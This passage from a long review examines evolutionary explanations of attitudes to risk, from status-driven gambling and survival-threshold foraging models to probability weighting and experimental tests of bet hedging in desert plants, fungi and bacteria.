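where u flattens as wealth rises and α measures the importance of rank. The curvature of V is u″(w) + αf′(w), where f is the density of people at each level of wealth. A person is willing to take fair bets where this is positive, which requires the number of people to rise steeply enough with wealth.

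For example, suppose someone with 20 units of wealth can bet 5 on a fair coin toss. Winning would move them past 30 percent of the population and losing would put them behind another 10 percent, so on average they gain 10 percentage points of rank. With logarithmic utility for wealth, the bet lowers their expected utility from wealth by about 0.032. They should therefore take it if α is more than 0.32, which means that moving from the bottom rank to the top would raise their utility by more than a 38 percent increase in wealth would.

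In a society where most people have middling wealth, this form of utility can make the poorest people cautious, those somewhat below the most common level of wealth willing to gamble, and everyone above that level cautious. Robson offers this as an explanation of why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had addressed the same puzzle in 1948 by assuming a utility function with the right shape. In Robson's version, the wealth levels at which people gamble depend on the distribution of wealth, so it can apply to both rich and poor countries. It also implies that near-equality is unstable, since a person at the lower edge of a tight cluster can pass most of the others with a small win. The journal version, Robson (1992), *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, adds that the distribution at which gambling stops can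 include a middle class.

When one person rises in rank, others fall, and gamblers don't compensate the people they overtake. Robson shows that bets can therefore be inefficient for society even when each gambler has reason to accept them. His evolutionary motive for the concern with status is a brief story about a caveman whose large mammoth wins him better company at dinner. In his 2001 survey, Robson still thought a biological origin for this concern was plausible, but that nobody had yet given a definitive account of it.

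Hopkins (2012), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, objects that models like Robson's predict the most gambling in equal societies and among people of intermediate wealth, whereas studies have found more crime in unequal societies. In his own model, people divide their wealth between consumption and a contest that rewards them by rank. Before the contest, they can take fair bets. More inequality in initial wealth reduces gambling, as in the earlier models, but more inequality in the rewards increases it. If the lowest reward is close to zero, a slightly better one is worth much more, so the people at the bottom gamble even if they are rich in absolute terms. Hopkins suggests that this is why risky behaviour is common among young men of low rank, since men's reproductive success varies more than women's.

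In the table, by contrast, a contest to avoid last place rewards caution, because the ten candidates start level and a sure 3 keeps a candidate clear of the bottom. Someone who starts behind has no such option. If nine rivals have a sure 3 and the tenth can choose between a sure 2 and an even chance of 0 or 4, the sure 2 comes last every time and the gamble only half the time. Rtischev gives an example from sailing, in which a crew that is behind may do well to leave the leader's course for one they expect to be slower. A severe penalty for coming last therefore makes people cautious if they are safely above the bottom and willing to gamble if they are already there.

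### Rank against shared risk

Competition for rank works against the aversion to aggregate risk. Suppose everyone in Dekel and Scotchmer's population competes in groups of ten and takes the sure 3, and a few individuals appear who always take the lottery. Each of them faces nine safe rivals and wins half the time, leaving ten offspring when it wins. If their lotteries are independent, the new type multiplies by about 5 per generation while it is rare. Without the contest, it would outgrow the safe type by a factor of only 3.5/3, or 1.17, per generation.

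If one coin decides for the whole type, the type multiplies by 10 after a 6 and vanishes after a 1, so it soon dies out. But suppose 90 percent of the gamblers draw a 6 in good generations and 10 percent do in bad ones. While the type is rare, it then multiplies by 9 or by 1, a geometric mean of 3 per generation. It keeps spreading until the correlation between two members' outcomes reaches 0.96, compared with 0.52 in the running example without a contest. Where reproduction depends on winning, selection can therefore favour gambles with a large shared component that it would otherwise have removed.

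The effect is weaker if all rivals face the same shock. A drought that halves every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged, so someone who cared only about rank would have no reason to fear it, even though it might halve the number of offspring the winners could raise.

### Inherited wealth

Contests favor gambling because the prizes go to the top, but inherited wealth can favor it without any contest. *Patrimony and the Evolution of Risk-Taking* (Stern, 2010) simulates competition between two asexual species that share limited resources. Each member of the safe species could expect 2 offspring before crowding reduced the number. Each member of the risky species took a separate gamble with the same average, such as a 10 percent chance of 20 offspring and otherwise none. Stern ran the simulation 10,000 times for each setting, continuing each run until one species died out.

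Without inheritance, the risky species lost more often than it won, and the bigger the gambles, the more often it lost. Population size made no difference, which seems odd given that Gillespie's penalty for individual variance shrinks as the population grows. Stern's explanation is that chance takes longer to eliminate a species in a larger population, so the smaller penalty has more time to act.

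Stern then let children inherit part of their parents' winnings or losses. With a share of one eleventh, the risky species won overwhelmingly, even when nine members in ten lost their gamble and left no offspring. It could also prevail when its gambles were unfair. The risky species does well because the next generation consists mostly of winners' children, who start with an advantage. In Stern's example, a polygamous society has twenty men, each able to support one wife and have one son. Ten of them stake everything on a 10 percent chance of a tenfold return. Nine go bankrupt and the tenth has ten sons, so the two groups are still equal in size. But each of those sons inherits a tenth of the winnings on top of his own savings. When they gamble, the one winner can have twenty sons, and the gamblers' descendants make up two thirds of the next generation.

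Heritable luck has a similar effect in Heller and Robson's model, but there children inherit the outcome itself, while in Stern's they inherit only one eleventh of the proceeds. The prize is large enough that a winner's child still starts with an expected 3.6 offspring instead of 2. Since losers leave no children, every later member of the species descends only from winners, and their expected number of offspring climbs towards 20. Stern acknowledges that such large increases in fertility are unrealistic. He got nearly the same results from a version in which wealthier families use up more resources, but that version limits the total population rather than the winners' advantage over the safe species.

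The model also omits sexual reproduction, which mixes the genes of gamblers and non-gamblers in each generation. Stern expects the advantage to survive this mixing as long as a parent's gains help the children, but he did not simulate it. He points to a set of closely related Y chromosomes, carried by about 8 percent of men across much of northern Asia, which geneticists attribute to Genghis Khan and his male relatives. Their descendants passed power down the male line for centuries. The example shows that inherited advantage can greatly expand a lineage, but it is not evidence that a taste for risk spread with it. Stern notes that nobody has found a gene for risk-taking on the Y chromosome.

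## Models of survival thresholds, loss aversion and probability weighting

In a contest, someone who would come last with a safe choice has reason to gamble. A hungry animal has the same reason, even without rivals, if a safe choice would leave it with less food than it needs to survive. Some models derive people's caution about gains and their willingness to gamble over losses from this kind of survival threshold. Others start from the brain's limited precision, or from the way one disastrous generation can undo the growth of many good ones.

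### The energy budget rule

A small bird in winter can't feed after dark, so it has to store enough energy by dusk to last the night. David Stephens derived a rule for such birds in 1981, building on work by Thomas Caraco. Houston, Fawcett and colleagues (2014), in *Clarifying the relationship between prospect theory and risk-sensitive foraging theory*, set out his model. A bird starts with reserves x₀, gains g per hour on average and has t hours of daylight left. If its reserves at dusk are below a critical level R, it starves. It can feed in either of two places, which offer the same average gain but differ in how variable the gain is, and it stays with its first choice all day. Its reserves at dusk then have a normal distribution with mean μ = x₀ + gt and a standard deviation σ that depends on the place. Its chance of starving is

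Φ( (R − μ)/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Suppose the bird needs 10 units:

| Expected reserves at dusk | Chance of starving, standard deviation 1 | Chance of starving, standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 31% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 98% | 69% |

Suppose a bird needs 10 units of food to survive and can forage in a steady place or a more variable one with the same average. If it expects 12 units, it dies in the steady place only when its intake falls more than two standard deviations below average, but in the variable place half a standard deviation is enough. If it expects 8, it survives only by finding at least 2 units more than average, which is more likely in the variable place. Under the energy budget rule, an animal should therefore avoid risk when it expects to meet its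 food requirement and seek risk when it expects to fall short.

The formula also shows how much average food a bird should give up to gain or avoid variability. A bird that expects 8 units in the steady place would do slightly better in the variable one even if it expected only 3 there, because its chance of starving would be 96 percent instead of 98. A bird that expects 12 in the steady place should stay there even if it could expect 17 in the variable one, because moving would raise its chance of starving from 2.3 to 4 percent.

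Houston and McNamara showed in the 1980s that the rule still holds if the bird can switch places during the day. It also holds if the bird can starve by day, except when its reserves are low. Animal experiments have given the rule mixed support.

The rule maximises one bird's chance of survival, which is also what selection favours in a large population if each bird's luck is independent. If the whole flock shared the same luck, the type would do better if its members spread out over places with independent conditions.

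### From a food requirement to prospect theory

McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov (2008), in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Prospect Theory Preferences*, used such a requirement to explain why people are cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. In their model, a person gets a variable amount of food from the environment and can add to it by choosing between a sure amount and a gamble with the same average. The person survives if the total exceeds the requirement.

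Suppose that survival again requires 10 units of food, that the food from the environment has a standard deviation of 2, and that the choice is between 2 more units for sure and a gamble with equal chances of 4 or nothing. Someone who expects 6 units from the environment has a 16 percent chance of surviving with the sure option and a 26 percent chance with the gamble. For someone who expects 10 units, the chances are 84 and 74 percent.

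The difference comes from the S-shaped relationship between expected food and survival. For the hungrier person, raising expected food from 6 to 8 units adds 14 percentage points to the chance of survival, and raising it from 8 to 10 adds 34. Because the second pair of units adds more than the first, an even chance of both pairs or neither is better than one pair for sure. Above the requirement, the first pair adds 34 points and the second only 14, so one pair for sure is better. McDermott and colleagues treat the requirement as prospect theory's reference point, so that expecting less than the requirement counts as facing a loss.

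McDermott and colleagues compare "bold" individuals, who always gamble, "meek" ones, who always take the sure amount, and "prospectors", who gamble only when food is scarce. Bold types do best in lasting scarcity, meek types in lasting plenty, and prospectors when conditions change too fast for selection to keep up. They acknowledge that if prospectors sometimes misjudge their situation, the simpler meek rule can beat them where food is always plentiful. They expect selection for prospectors to have been strongest among people who lived close to the survival threshold, as prehistoric hunter-gatherers probably did.

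The model was built to produce caution above a reference point and risk-taking below it, so finding that pattern is not evidence for the model. The model also predicts that people follow the pattern more closely when lives are at stake than when money is, which is a more informative test. McDermott and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Fagley and Miller in which participants took more risks with lives than with money. But participants did so for both gains and losses, whereas the model predicts a larger difference between gains and losses when lives are at stake.

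Another result they cite better supports the underlying logic. Rode and colleagues suggested in 1999 that people avoid gambles with unknown odds because the outcomes tend to be variable. If so, people should prefer unknown odds when they need more than the average outcome, and in the experiments they did.

### What a survival threshold leaves out

Houston and colleagues object that the requirement is the wrong kind of reference point. Prospect theory deals with changes, whereas the foraging model depends on whether reserves at the end of the day exceed a fixed level. A bird that expected 14 units and now expects 12 has suffered a loss, but it still expects to exceed its requirement of 10 and should stay cautious. Someone who behaved as prospect theory describes might gamble to win back the 2 units. For the foraging curve to reproduce this, its steepest point would have to move with the animal's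 current reserves, and Houston and colleagues find no model that explains why it should.

The threshold doesn't explain loss aversion either. McDermott's curve is symmetric, so at the requirement a small gain and an equal loss change the chance of survival by the same amount. In Stephens's model, a gain there raises the chance of survival by more than an equal loss lowers it. Suppose a bird expects to find the 10 units it needs to survive the night and can feed in a place with a standard deviation of 1 or one with a standard deviation of 4. Its chance of survival is 50 percent in either place. With one more unit it would choose the steadier place and survive with a probability of 84 percent, and with one unit less it would choose the more variable place and survive with a probability of 40 percent. The gain therefore adds 34 percentage points to its chance of survival, while the loss subtracts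 only 10.

McDermott and colleagues, among others, have argued that selection should produce loss aversion because a loss can kill while a gain merely helps. Houston and colleagues reply that how much an animal loses by dying depends on its reproductive value, the number of offspring it can expect over the rest of its life, given its present state. An animal with poor prospects has little to lose by risking its life. Some relationships between reserves and reproductive value could imply loss aversion, but a modeller would have to derive them from the biology of the species.

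The S-shape depends on the model's assumptions. McDermott's curve assumes that food beyond the requirement is worthless, but a bird that ends the night with spare reserves is more likely to survive the next day. Heavier birds may also be easier prey. When Houston and colleagues calculated the best strategy over several days, or put an upper limit on reserves, the curve was no longer symmetric.

A survival threshold also cannot explain probability weighting. An animal that maximises its chance of survival weights each outcome by its true probability, so it satisfies the independence axiom. Robson cites a 1986 model by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler that uses this fact to defend expected utility theory. In their model, individuals accumulate wealth through a series of gambles and die if it runs out, and those who maximise their chance of surviving to the end behave as the theory predicts.

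There may also be less to explain than these models assume. *The evolutionary explanation of what?* argues that prospect theory's fourfold pattern, in which people avoid risk when gains are likely or losses unlikely and seek it when gains are unlikely or losses likely, is not universal. It also argues that foraging models do not account for the variety of choices people make between gambles for money. Such variation is a serious problem for any account that treats the pattern as a fixed human adaptation, but less of a problem for the energy budget rule, which predicts that attitudes vary with need.

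### A brain with limited resolution

An alternative explanation for reference points is that the brain cannot register every difference in value. Robson compares the brain to a voltmeter, which gives a useful reading only if its range suits the voltage. The needle barely moves if the range is too high and jumps to the top if it is too low.

He illustrates this with an individual who chooses between two amounts drawn from the same distribution but can tell only whether each is above or below a threshold. If both are on the same side, the individual has to guess. The probability of choosing the smaller amount is lowest, at 25 percent, when the threshold is at the median. With N thresholds, the best placement divides the possible amounts into N + 1 equally likely bands, and the probability of a mistake is 1/(2(N + 1)), which is 5 percent for nine thresholds.

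An individual's utility from an amount is then the number of thresholds the amount exceeds. As the number of thresholds grows, utility becomes nearly proportional to the share of possible amounts that are smaller. Utility rises steeply where outcomes are common and slowly where they are rare, so it is S-shaped if most outcomes cluster around a typical level. The utility function should also shift when circumstances change.

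This model can make losses count more than gains, but only for some people. Suppose food has a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. For someone who has 12 units, losing 2 crosses 34 percent of the thresholds and gaining 2 crosses only 14 percent, so the loss weighs about 2.5 times as much as the gain. For someone who has 8 units, the gain weighs about 2.5 times as much as the loss, and for someone who has 10, they weigh the same. Even for the person with 12, the ratio approaches 1 as the stakes shrink, whereas prospect theory has a kink at the reference point.

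Luis Rayo and Gary Becker reached a similar conclusion in 2007 from different assumptions. They modelled happiness as a scale with upper and lower limits that cannot register very small differences, and found that selection would make it steepest around the outcome a person can expect. Nick Netzer pointed out in 2009 that selection should minimise the fitness lost through mistakes, not the number of mistakes. Confusing two similar amounts loses little fitness, so the best scale is still steeper at common outcomes, but less so than Robson's. If one amount is eight times as common as another, Robson's scale is eight times as steep at the more common amount, and Netzer's is four times as steep.

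Robson cites neurological evidence for an adaptive scale. Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported in 1999 that many neurons in one region of the monkey brain responded more strongly to the better of two available rewards. The same reward produced a stronger response when the alternative was worse than when the alternative was better. This supports the idea that the brain values rewards relative to one another, but it doesn't establish the more distinctive prediction that the scale is steepest where outcomes are most common.

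The model also concerns choices between certain amounts. It implies attitudes to risk only if the brain uses the same scale to average the outcomes of a gamble. Those attitudes would then be mistakes, because an S-shaped scale understates large gains and large losses. Herold and Netzer (2015), in *Second-Best Probability Weighting*, argue that distorted probabilities evolved to compensate for these mistakes.

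For example, suppose that a person values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus its square root. A fair bet that wins 99 with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise loses 1 would seem terrible, because the person values the prize at only about 10. The bet would seem fair if the person gave the win a weight of 9 percent and the loss 91 percent. The reverse bet, which wins 1 with a probability of 99 percent and otherwise loses 99, would need the same weights to seem fair, with 9 percent on the unlikely outcome and 91 percent on the likely one. These weights match the pattern in prospect theory, which also raises small probabilities and lowers large ones.

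Herold and Netzer conclude that correcting people's probability weighting without also changing how they value outcomes can be counterproductive. Their explanation derives the weighting from the S-shaped value function, so it predicts the weighting. It also suggests testing whether people whose valuations are more strongly curved distort probabilities more, as they should if the two distortions evolved to offset each other.

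Imprecise memory can produce attitudes to risk even without a utility scale. Robson describes a 1991 theory by Juan Reboreda and Alex Kacelnik, which assumes that larger amounts are harder to remember exactly, in line with Weber's law. In his example, an animal chooses between a sure 2 units and a gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal chance. It remembers the 2 as anything from 1 to 3, the 4 as anything from 2 to 6, and the 0 exactly. If it recalls one value for each option and picks the larger, it chooses the sure amount 53 percent of the time. If the numbers are delays before a reward, it picks the shorter one and chooses the gamble 53 percent of the time. The same assumption predicts risk aversion about amounts and risk seeking about delays, which makes the theory easier to refute than one designed to fit only one of these attitudes.

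### Pessimism about rare disasters

Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, attribute distorted probabilities to the effect of shared risk on long-run growth. Their first example is herders in northern Kenya, who keep both goats and camels although goat herds grow three times as fast, even after allowing for goats' heavier losses in droughts. Households with a mixed herd of mostly camels have a nearly 70 percent chance of lasting in the long run, compared with 0.4 percent for households that keep only goats. A household that loses everything in one drought cannot recover in later good years.

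In Price and Jones's model, people judge options by the expected number of births or the expected chance of survival, because these are easier to estimate than long-run fitness. These measures overstate long-run fitness when conditions vary from year to year, since variation shared across the population lowers long-run growth. Price and Jones propose that selection corrected this by making people give too much weight to bad outcomes.

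They use rank-dependent utility, in which a person ranks outcomes from best to worst and applies a weighting function w to the probability θ of doing at least as well as each one. An outcome's weight is the increase in w when its probability is added to that of all better outcomes. A pessimistic person has w(θ) below θ, which shifts weight from better outcomes to worse ones.

For the shared lottery over 1 or 6 offspring, the typical growth factor of 2.45 equals an average that puts 71 percent of the weight on the 1 and 29 percent on the 6. If everyone instead leaves 3 offspring in 99 generations out of 100 and 0.01 in the other, the typical growth factor is 2.83. An average matches that only if the disaster gets a weight of 5.6 percent, rather than its actual probability of 1 percent. A disaster that left no offspring at all would need a weight of 100 percent, because a single zero makes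 the typical growth factor zero. Price and Jones call this an intolerance for zeros.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not require distorted probabilities. A person who used the true probabilities and the logarithm of offspring would make the same choices. The weights appear because Price and Jones assume that utility can only translate consumption into births and survival, so the probabilities must include the correction for risk. To this extent, the pessimism results from that assumption.

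The predicted weights also differ from those that experiments usually find. People tend to overweight small probabilities of both large gains and large losses, while a consistently pessimistic person would underweight the chance of winning a lottery. Price and Jones respond that the experimental estimates confuse probability weights with the curvature of utility. This is a fair concern, but their model doesn't explain why people would buy lottery tickets. The model also implies that in a large population, selection should favour pessimism about shared risks but almost none about private ones. A test could compare the two, but most laboratory gambles are private.

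Price and Jones's model and the energy budget rule agree about the very poor once the safe option is specified, although they seem to conflict. Price and Jones expect people close to the edge of survival to be especially cautious, and cite evidence that few of the poorest people are entrepreneurs by choice, whereas the energy budget rule predicts that they will gamble. If the safe option keeps a household alive, both favour it. If it leads to near-certain starvation, as for the bird that expects 8 units, both favour the gamble. The Kenyan herders fit this pattern, since they greatly increase their share of camels once their wealth passes a certain level.

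### Decisive and trivial gambles

Whether selection favours caution also depends on how much of an individual's reproduction depends on the choice. Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, write fitness as (1 − s)W + s × reward, where W is what the individual has regardless of the choice and s is the importance of the choice. They assume that everyone who makes the same choice gets the same reward, so selection favours the highest geometric mean of fitness. If W is 1, the type that takes a lottery paying 1 or 6 with equal probability grows faster than the type that takes a sure 3 when s is below 0.25, and more slowly when s is above 0.25. A population that applied the same caution to every choice would therefore grow more slowly than it could when choices are less important.

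Fan and colleagues use this to explain the Allais paradox, a violation of the independence axiom. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, 82 percent of people preferred a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But 83 percent preferred a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. Removing a 66 percent chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so under expected utility theory anyone who prefers the sure $2,400 in the first should prefer the 34 percent chance of $2,400 in the second.

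For someone with $14,000, the model fits what most people chose in both cases if s is above 0.843 in the first choice and below 0.843 in the second. Fan and colleagues interpret s as the attention a person gives to a choice, and suggest that a guaranteed $2,400 gets more attention. They do not measure attention separately, so the model can fit the paradox but does not predict it.

The importance of a choice also affects how preferences over private gambles evolve, through Gillespie's penalty for individual variance in small populations. In one simulated population, each individual gambles once in its life. It inherits a number χ between 0 and 1, and receives a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise nothing. Every gamble has an average payoff of 1, so selection in a large population should not favor any value of χ. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, the population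 size stays fixed, and 1 percent of offspring get a new random χ.

Across 1,000 runs with 100 individuals each, the average χ after 950 generations was 0.69, compared with 0.5 if selection had no effect. Populations of 50 also became cautious, but those of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or no preference. The difference follows from Gillespie's formula, in which effective fitness falls by the variance of the payoff divided by the population size. The variance here is 1/χ − 1, so an even chance of 2 or nothing lowers effective fitness by 1 percent in a population of 100 and by 0.01 percent in a population of 10,000.

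The formula does not directly cover groups, so the simulation is more informative about them. When 16,384 individuals lived in 128 groups of 128, caution evolved much as it would have in a single group of 128, even when half of each group moved elsewhere every generation. This happened because individuals competed for places only within their group. If successful groups could grow at the expense of others, competition would extend to the whole population and the effect should weaken.

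Caution also disappeared when each individual received a large guaranteed payoff in addition to the gamble, or repeated the gamble many times. This mechanism could therefore explain caution about rare, decisive events such as competition for a mate, but not about everyday choices.

### A simulation in which risk seekers win

Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, report the opposite result. They simulated 45,000 individuals with 15 strategies, each combining one of three attitudes to risk with one of five ways of perceiving probabilities. In each of 100 generations, everyone chose between the same two gambles, each with a prize of 10 to 100 and a probability of 5 to 95 percent. The larger the difference in value between the gambles, the more likely individuals were to choose the one they valued more.

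Wu and Pulcu repeated this in 10,000 environments. A risk-seeking strategy with accurate probabilities did best when choices were very noisy, and a risk-neutral one did best when choices were more consistent. When 1,000 strategies with random settings competed in each environment, most winners were ones that Wu and Pulcu classify as risk-seeking.

In the simulation, a strategy's fitness depends on the expected value of the options it chooses, so variance neither helps nor harms it, and idiosyncratic and aggregate risk are equivalent. The best strategy is always to choose the option with the higher expected value, and risk seekers can win only by making fewer mistakes in that choice. These results therefore do not show that selection favours variance.

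Risk-seeking agents make fewer mistakes because of how the model represents noise. The utility of a prize m is m raised to a power, which is 1 for risk-neutral agents and 1.5 for risk-seeking ones. Suppose that one gamble offers a 50 percent chance of winning 50 and another offers a 50 percent chance of winning 40. At a high level of noise, a risk-neutral agent chooses the better gamble 73 percent of the time. For a risk-seeking agent, the difference in expected utility is ten times as large, so the agent chooses the better gamble almost every time. Risk seeking thus reduces the effect of noise by enlarging the differences in utility, an advantage that would disappear if the noise grew in proportion to the utilities.

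The most successful strategy is almost risk neutral. It raises prizes to the power 1.88, which alone would make it risk-seeking, but it also underweights probabilities, roughly by raising them to the power 1.86. The two effects nearly cancel, so it ranks gambles almost by expected value. With the published settings, its certainty equivalent is about 50.5 for a 50 percent chance of 100 and about 9.9 for a 10 percent chance of 100. Wu and Pulcu attribute its success to tracking differences in expected value more precisely.

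They also suggest that stronger competition promotes risk seeking and that this may help explain gambling addiction and the behaviour of financial traders. Their evidence for this effect is weak, because the correlation between the number of competing strategies and the winner's risk seeking was 0.35 across eight data points, with a p-value of 0.40. The simulated choices involved no losses, so the model has no bearing on loss aversion or on gamblers who try to win back their losses.

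## Tests of selection in microbes and desert plants

Wu and Pulcu's risk seekers won largely because of how the simulation represented noise. Researchers who study living populations don't have to write the rules of reproduction. In a few species, they can watch selection act over many generations or count seeds at the same sites for decades. Most of this work concerns dormancy, in which some seeds or spores stay inactive while others grow.

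### Cohen's germination model

Cohen's 1966 model of how many of an annual plant's seeds should germinate each year works for any probability distribution of yields and allows for some dormant seeds to decay in the soil. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* describes a version with only two kinds of year. A seed that germinates leaves Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed survives until the next year with probability V in either kind of year.

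If a fraction G of the seeds germinates, the type multiplies by GY + (1 − G)V in a good year and by (1 − G)V in a bad one. When good years have probability p, the long-run growth rate is

p ln[ GY + (1 − G)V ] + (1 − p) ln[ (1 − G)V ]

and the fraction that maximises it is

G = (pY − V)/(Y − V)

as long as pY is greater than V. If a successful seedling leaves far more seeds than a dormant seed is worth, G is close to p. The plant should then hold back about as large a share of its seeds as the share of bad years, which is probability matching again.

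Suppose that three years in four are good, that Y is 10 and that half of the dormant seeds survive each year:

| Seeds that germinate | Growth factor, good year | Growth factor, bad year | Arithmetic mean | Typical growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 7.50 | extinct |
| 90% | 9.05 | 0.05 | 6.80 | 2.47 |
| 74% | 7.53 | 0.13 | 5.68 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 5.25 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.45 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

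A plant that holds back a quarter of its seeds gives up a quarter of its average yield. Full germination ends in extinction, as does always nesting in the valley. Rees (1994) points out that full dormancy does too, because the seeds decay. With these numbers, maximising the arithmetic mean favours full germination whenever more than one year in twenty is good, so the two rules give very different predictions.

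### What counts as evidence

Dormancy alone does not show that a plant is hedging. Seeds may instead respond to rain or temperature and germinate when conditions suit them. Gremer, Kimball and Venable call this predictive germination in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, and their models of 12 species allow for strategies that combine it with bet hedging. Seeds might not need an outside signal. If bad spells tend to last about the same number of years, as *Internal cues* assumes, the time a seed has spent in the soil helps predict when conditions will improve.

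A trait counts as bet hedging only if it lowers both the arithmetic mean of fitness and its variance between generations, and raises geometric mean fitness. To check this for a seed bank, the store of dormant seeds in the soil, researchers have to measure seed survival underground, germination, and seeds per plant over many years. They also have to calculate the fitness that plants without dormancy would have had, because such plants usually don't grow at the site.

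Bad years matter most in this calculation, and a short study can easily miss them. A four-year study of the plant in the table would have a 32 percent chance of including only good years, which would make full germination look best. Okabe and colleagues add that researchers can usually estimate the average growth rate under given conditions, but often not the distribution around it. They also cite a result that when the geometric means of two types differ by about 0.01, the type more likely to take over can change at a population size of about 100. So even if all three quantities are measured correctly, a small population may not have evolved as the geometric mean predicts.

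### Desert annuals

Ecologists have followed winter annuals on Tumamoc Hill in Arizona for decades. Rainfall during the growing season drives most of the variation in how many seeds the plants produce, and some species are more sensitive to it than others. The Desert Laboratory's page *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* reports, from 21 years of these data, that the more sensitive species germinate a smaller fraction of their seeds, as Cohen's model implies. Average germination ranged from roughly 10 to 80 percent in a 2007 paper by the ecologist Lawrence Venable, which the page cites.

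That is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but each species is only one data point, and species differ in more than their exposure to drought. For example, *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* notes that the thickness of a seed's coat can affect its survival underground, which changes the value of delaying germination.

In 2014, Jennifer Gremer and Venable combined 30 years of data with several kinds of model, according to the Ecological Society of America's *Jennifer Gremer and Larry Venable’s bet-hedging wins them the #ESA2016 Mercer Award* (2016). In *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns* (2023), Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues count this study among the few that found all three signs of bet hedging at once. Low germination suited the species whose reproduction varied most and whose dormant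 seeds survived best. But models that ignored crowding, as Cohen's does, tended to predict more germination than Gremer and Venable saw in the field.

Crowding probably accounts for some of the difference. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the ground produces the same total number of seeds in every good year, however many seedlings share it. After a run of good years there are many seedlings and each leaves few seeds, so germinating is worth less. With the other numbers from the table, the germination fraction that no other type can outgrow falls from 74 to 65 percent.

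### A plant that does not fit

Siegmund and colleagues ran the same kind of test on *Clarkia xantiana*, a winter annual, in 20 populations in California's southern Sierra Nevada. From 2006 to 2020 they counted seedlings, fruiting plants, fruits and seeds. They also buried mesh bags of 100 seeds to measure how many survived and how many sprouted. For each population, they compared growth at the measured germination fraction with the growth expected if every seed germinated at once.

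Removing the seed bank raised both the arithmetic mean and the variance in all 20 populations, but lowered long-run growth in only 7. Some of those 7 cases may reflect years in which no plant in a population set seed, which happened 12 times and would leave a population without dormant seeds extinct. When the comparison plant kept 1 percent of its seeds dormant, the real seed bank gave higher long-run growth in only 4 populations.

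The predicted germination fractions also fit poorly. The model predicted some dormancy in 13 populations, but its optimal germination fractions were often two to five times the observed ones, which were below 30 percent in every population. Populations with higher predicted fractions didn't have higher observed ones. Germination also wasn't lower where reproduction varied more or where dormant seeds survived better.

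A failure that happens once in fifty years on average has about a 74 percent chance of not occurring during a fifteen-year record. However, with the yields in the table, a risk that rare justifies holding back only about 2 percent of seeds, and these plants hold back more than 70 percent. Siegmund and colleagues also considered whether they had missed seedlings that died before the yearly count or came up after it, but they doubt this could explain so large a gap. They conclude that bet hedging alone does not explain the pattern.

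They also note that earlier comparisons between populations of one species had failed to link germination to environmental variability. The theory has better explained differences between desert species, whose germination fractions vary much more. The narrower range within a species makes a real relationship harder to detect, but it doesn't explain why the predicted fractions were so much higher than the observed ones.

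### Evolving dormancy in a fungus

Graham, Smith and Simons (2014), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*, controlled the frequency of bad years, which field researchers cannot do. *Neurospora crassa* is a bread mould whose sexual spores can either germinate or stay dormant. The experiment let the dormant fraction evolve under five regimes, which differed in how often unpredictable bad years occurred.

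Cohen's model predicted dormancy in proportion to the frequency of bad years. If selection instead maximised the arithmetic mean, dormancy should have disappeared wherever bad years were less common than good ones, just as every animal in the nesting example would go to the valley. Graham and colleagues measured 88 independently evolving samples from 12 genetic lineages and found that the final dormant fraction was proportional to the frequency of bad years. Dormancy rose in some samples and fell in others, as predicted from their starting levels. Laboratory conditions that generally favoured more dormancy, or less, could not have produced both changes.

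This experiment gives the most direct support for the geometric mean among these studies, because the researchers varied the cause and the rival rule predicted a different result. However, the regimes differed in how often bad years occurred, not in whether the spores shared them. It would be useful to add a regime in which spores met bad conditions separately, with the same fraction affected in every generation. If that fraction were below half, dormancy should evolve towards zero.

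### Bacteria that switch at random

The fungus already had dormant spores, so selection only had to adjust their number. Getting hedging to evolve where none exists is harder. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* explains that an experimenter would need to repeatedly favour a change in one gene and then its reversal. But bacteria that have evolved antibiotic resistance usually become sensitive again through a mutation in a different gene, and one of the paper's authors tried such an experiment without success.

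Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, avoided the problem by favouring any new form. They put 12 lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* through 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken broth. Each round lasted until some cells formed colonies that had a heritable difference in appearance from those of the round's founder. The researchers then discarded the common type and used cells from one new colony to start the next round in the other environment.

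In most lines, each new form had to come from a new mutation. In two of the 12 lines, a type evolved whose cells switch at random between having a capsule (a coating of sugar polymers) and having none, so its colonies come in two forms. Both switching types lasted through the remaining seven rounds. Switching did not evolve in any of the control lines, in which the researchers always kept the ancestral form.

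To find out why one of these types had lasted, Beaumont and colleagues put it through the same regime but ignored the colony forms that its switching produced. New types drove it to extinction every time, so it had survived by switching rather than by growing faster. Its genome differed from the original ancestor's by nine mutations. The last one, a single-letter change in the gene *carB*, was enough to cause switching. The same mutation also caused switching in the original ancestor but gave it no clear advantage. When the researchers repeated one round, switching evolved in 3 of 36 populations founded by the type's immediate ancestor and in none of 138 founded by the original ancestor.

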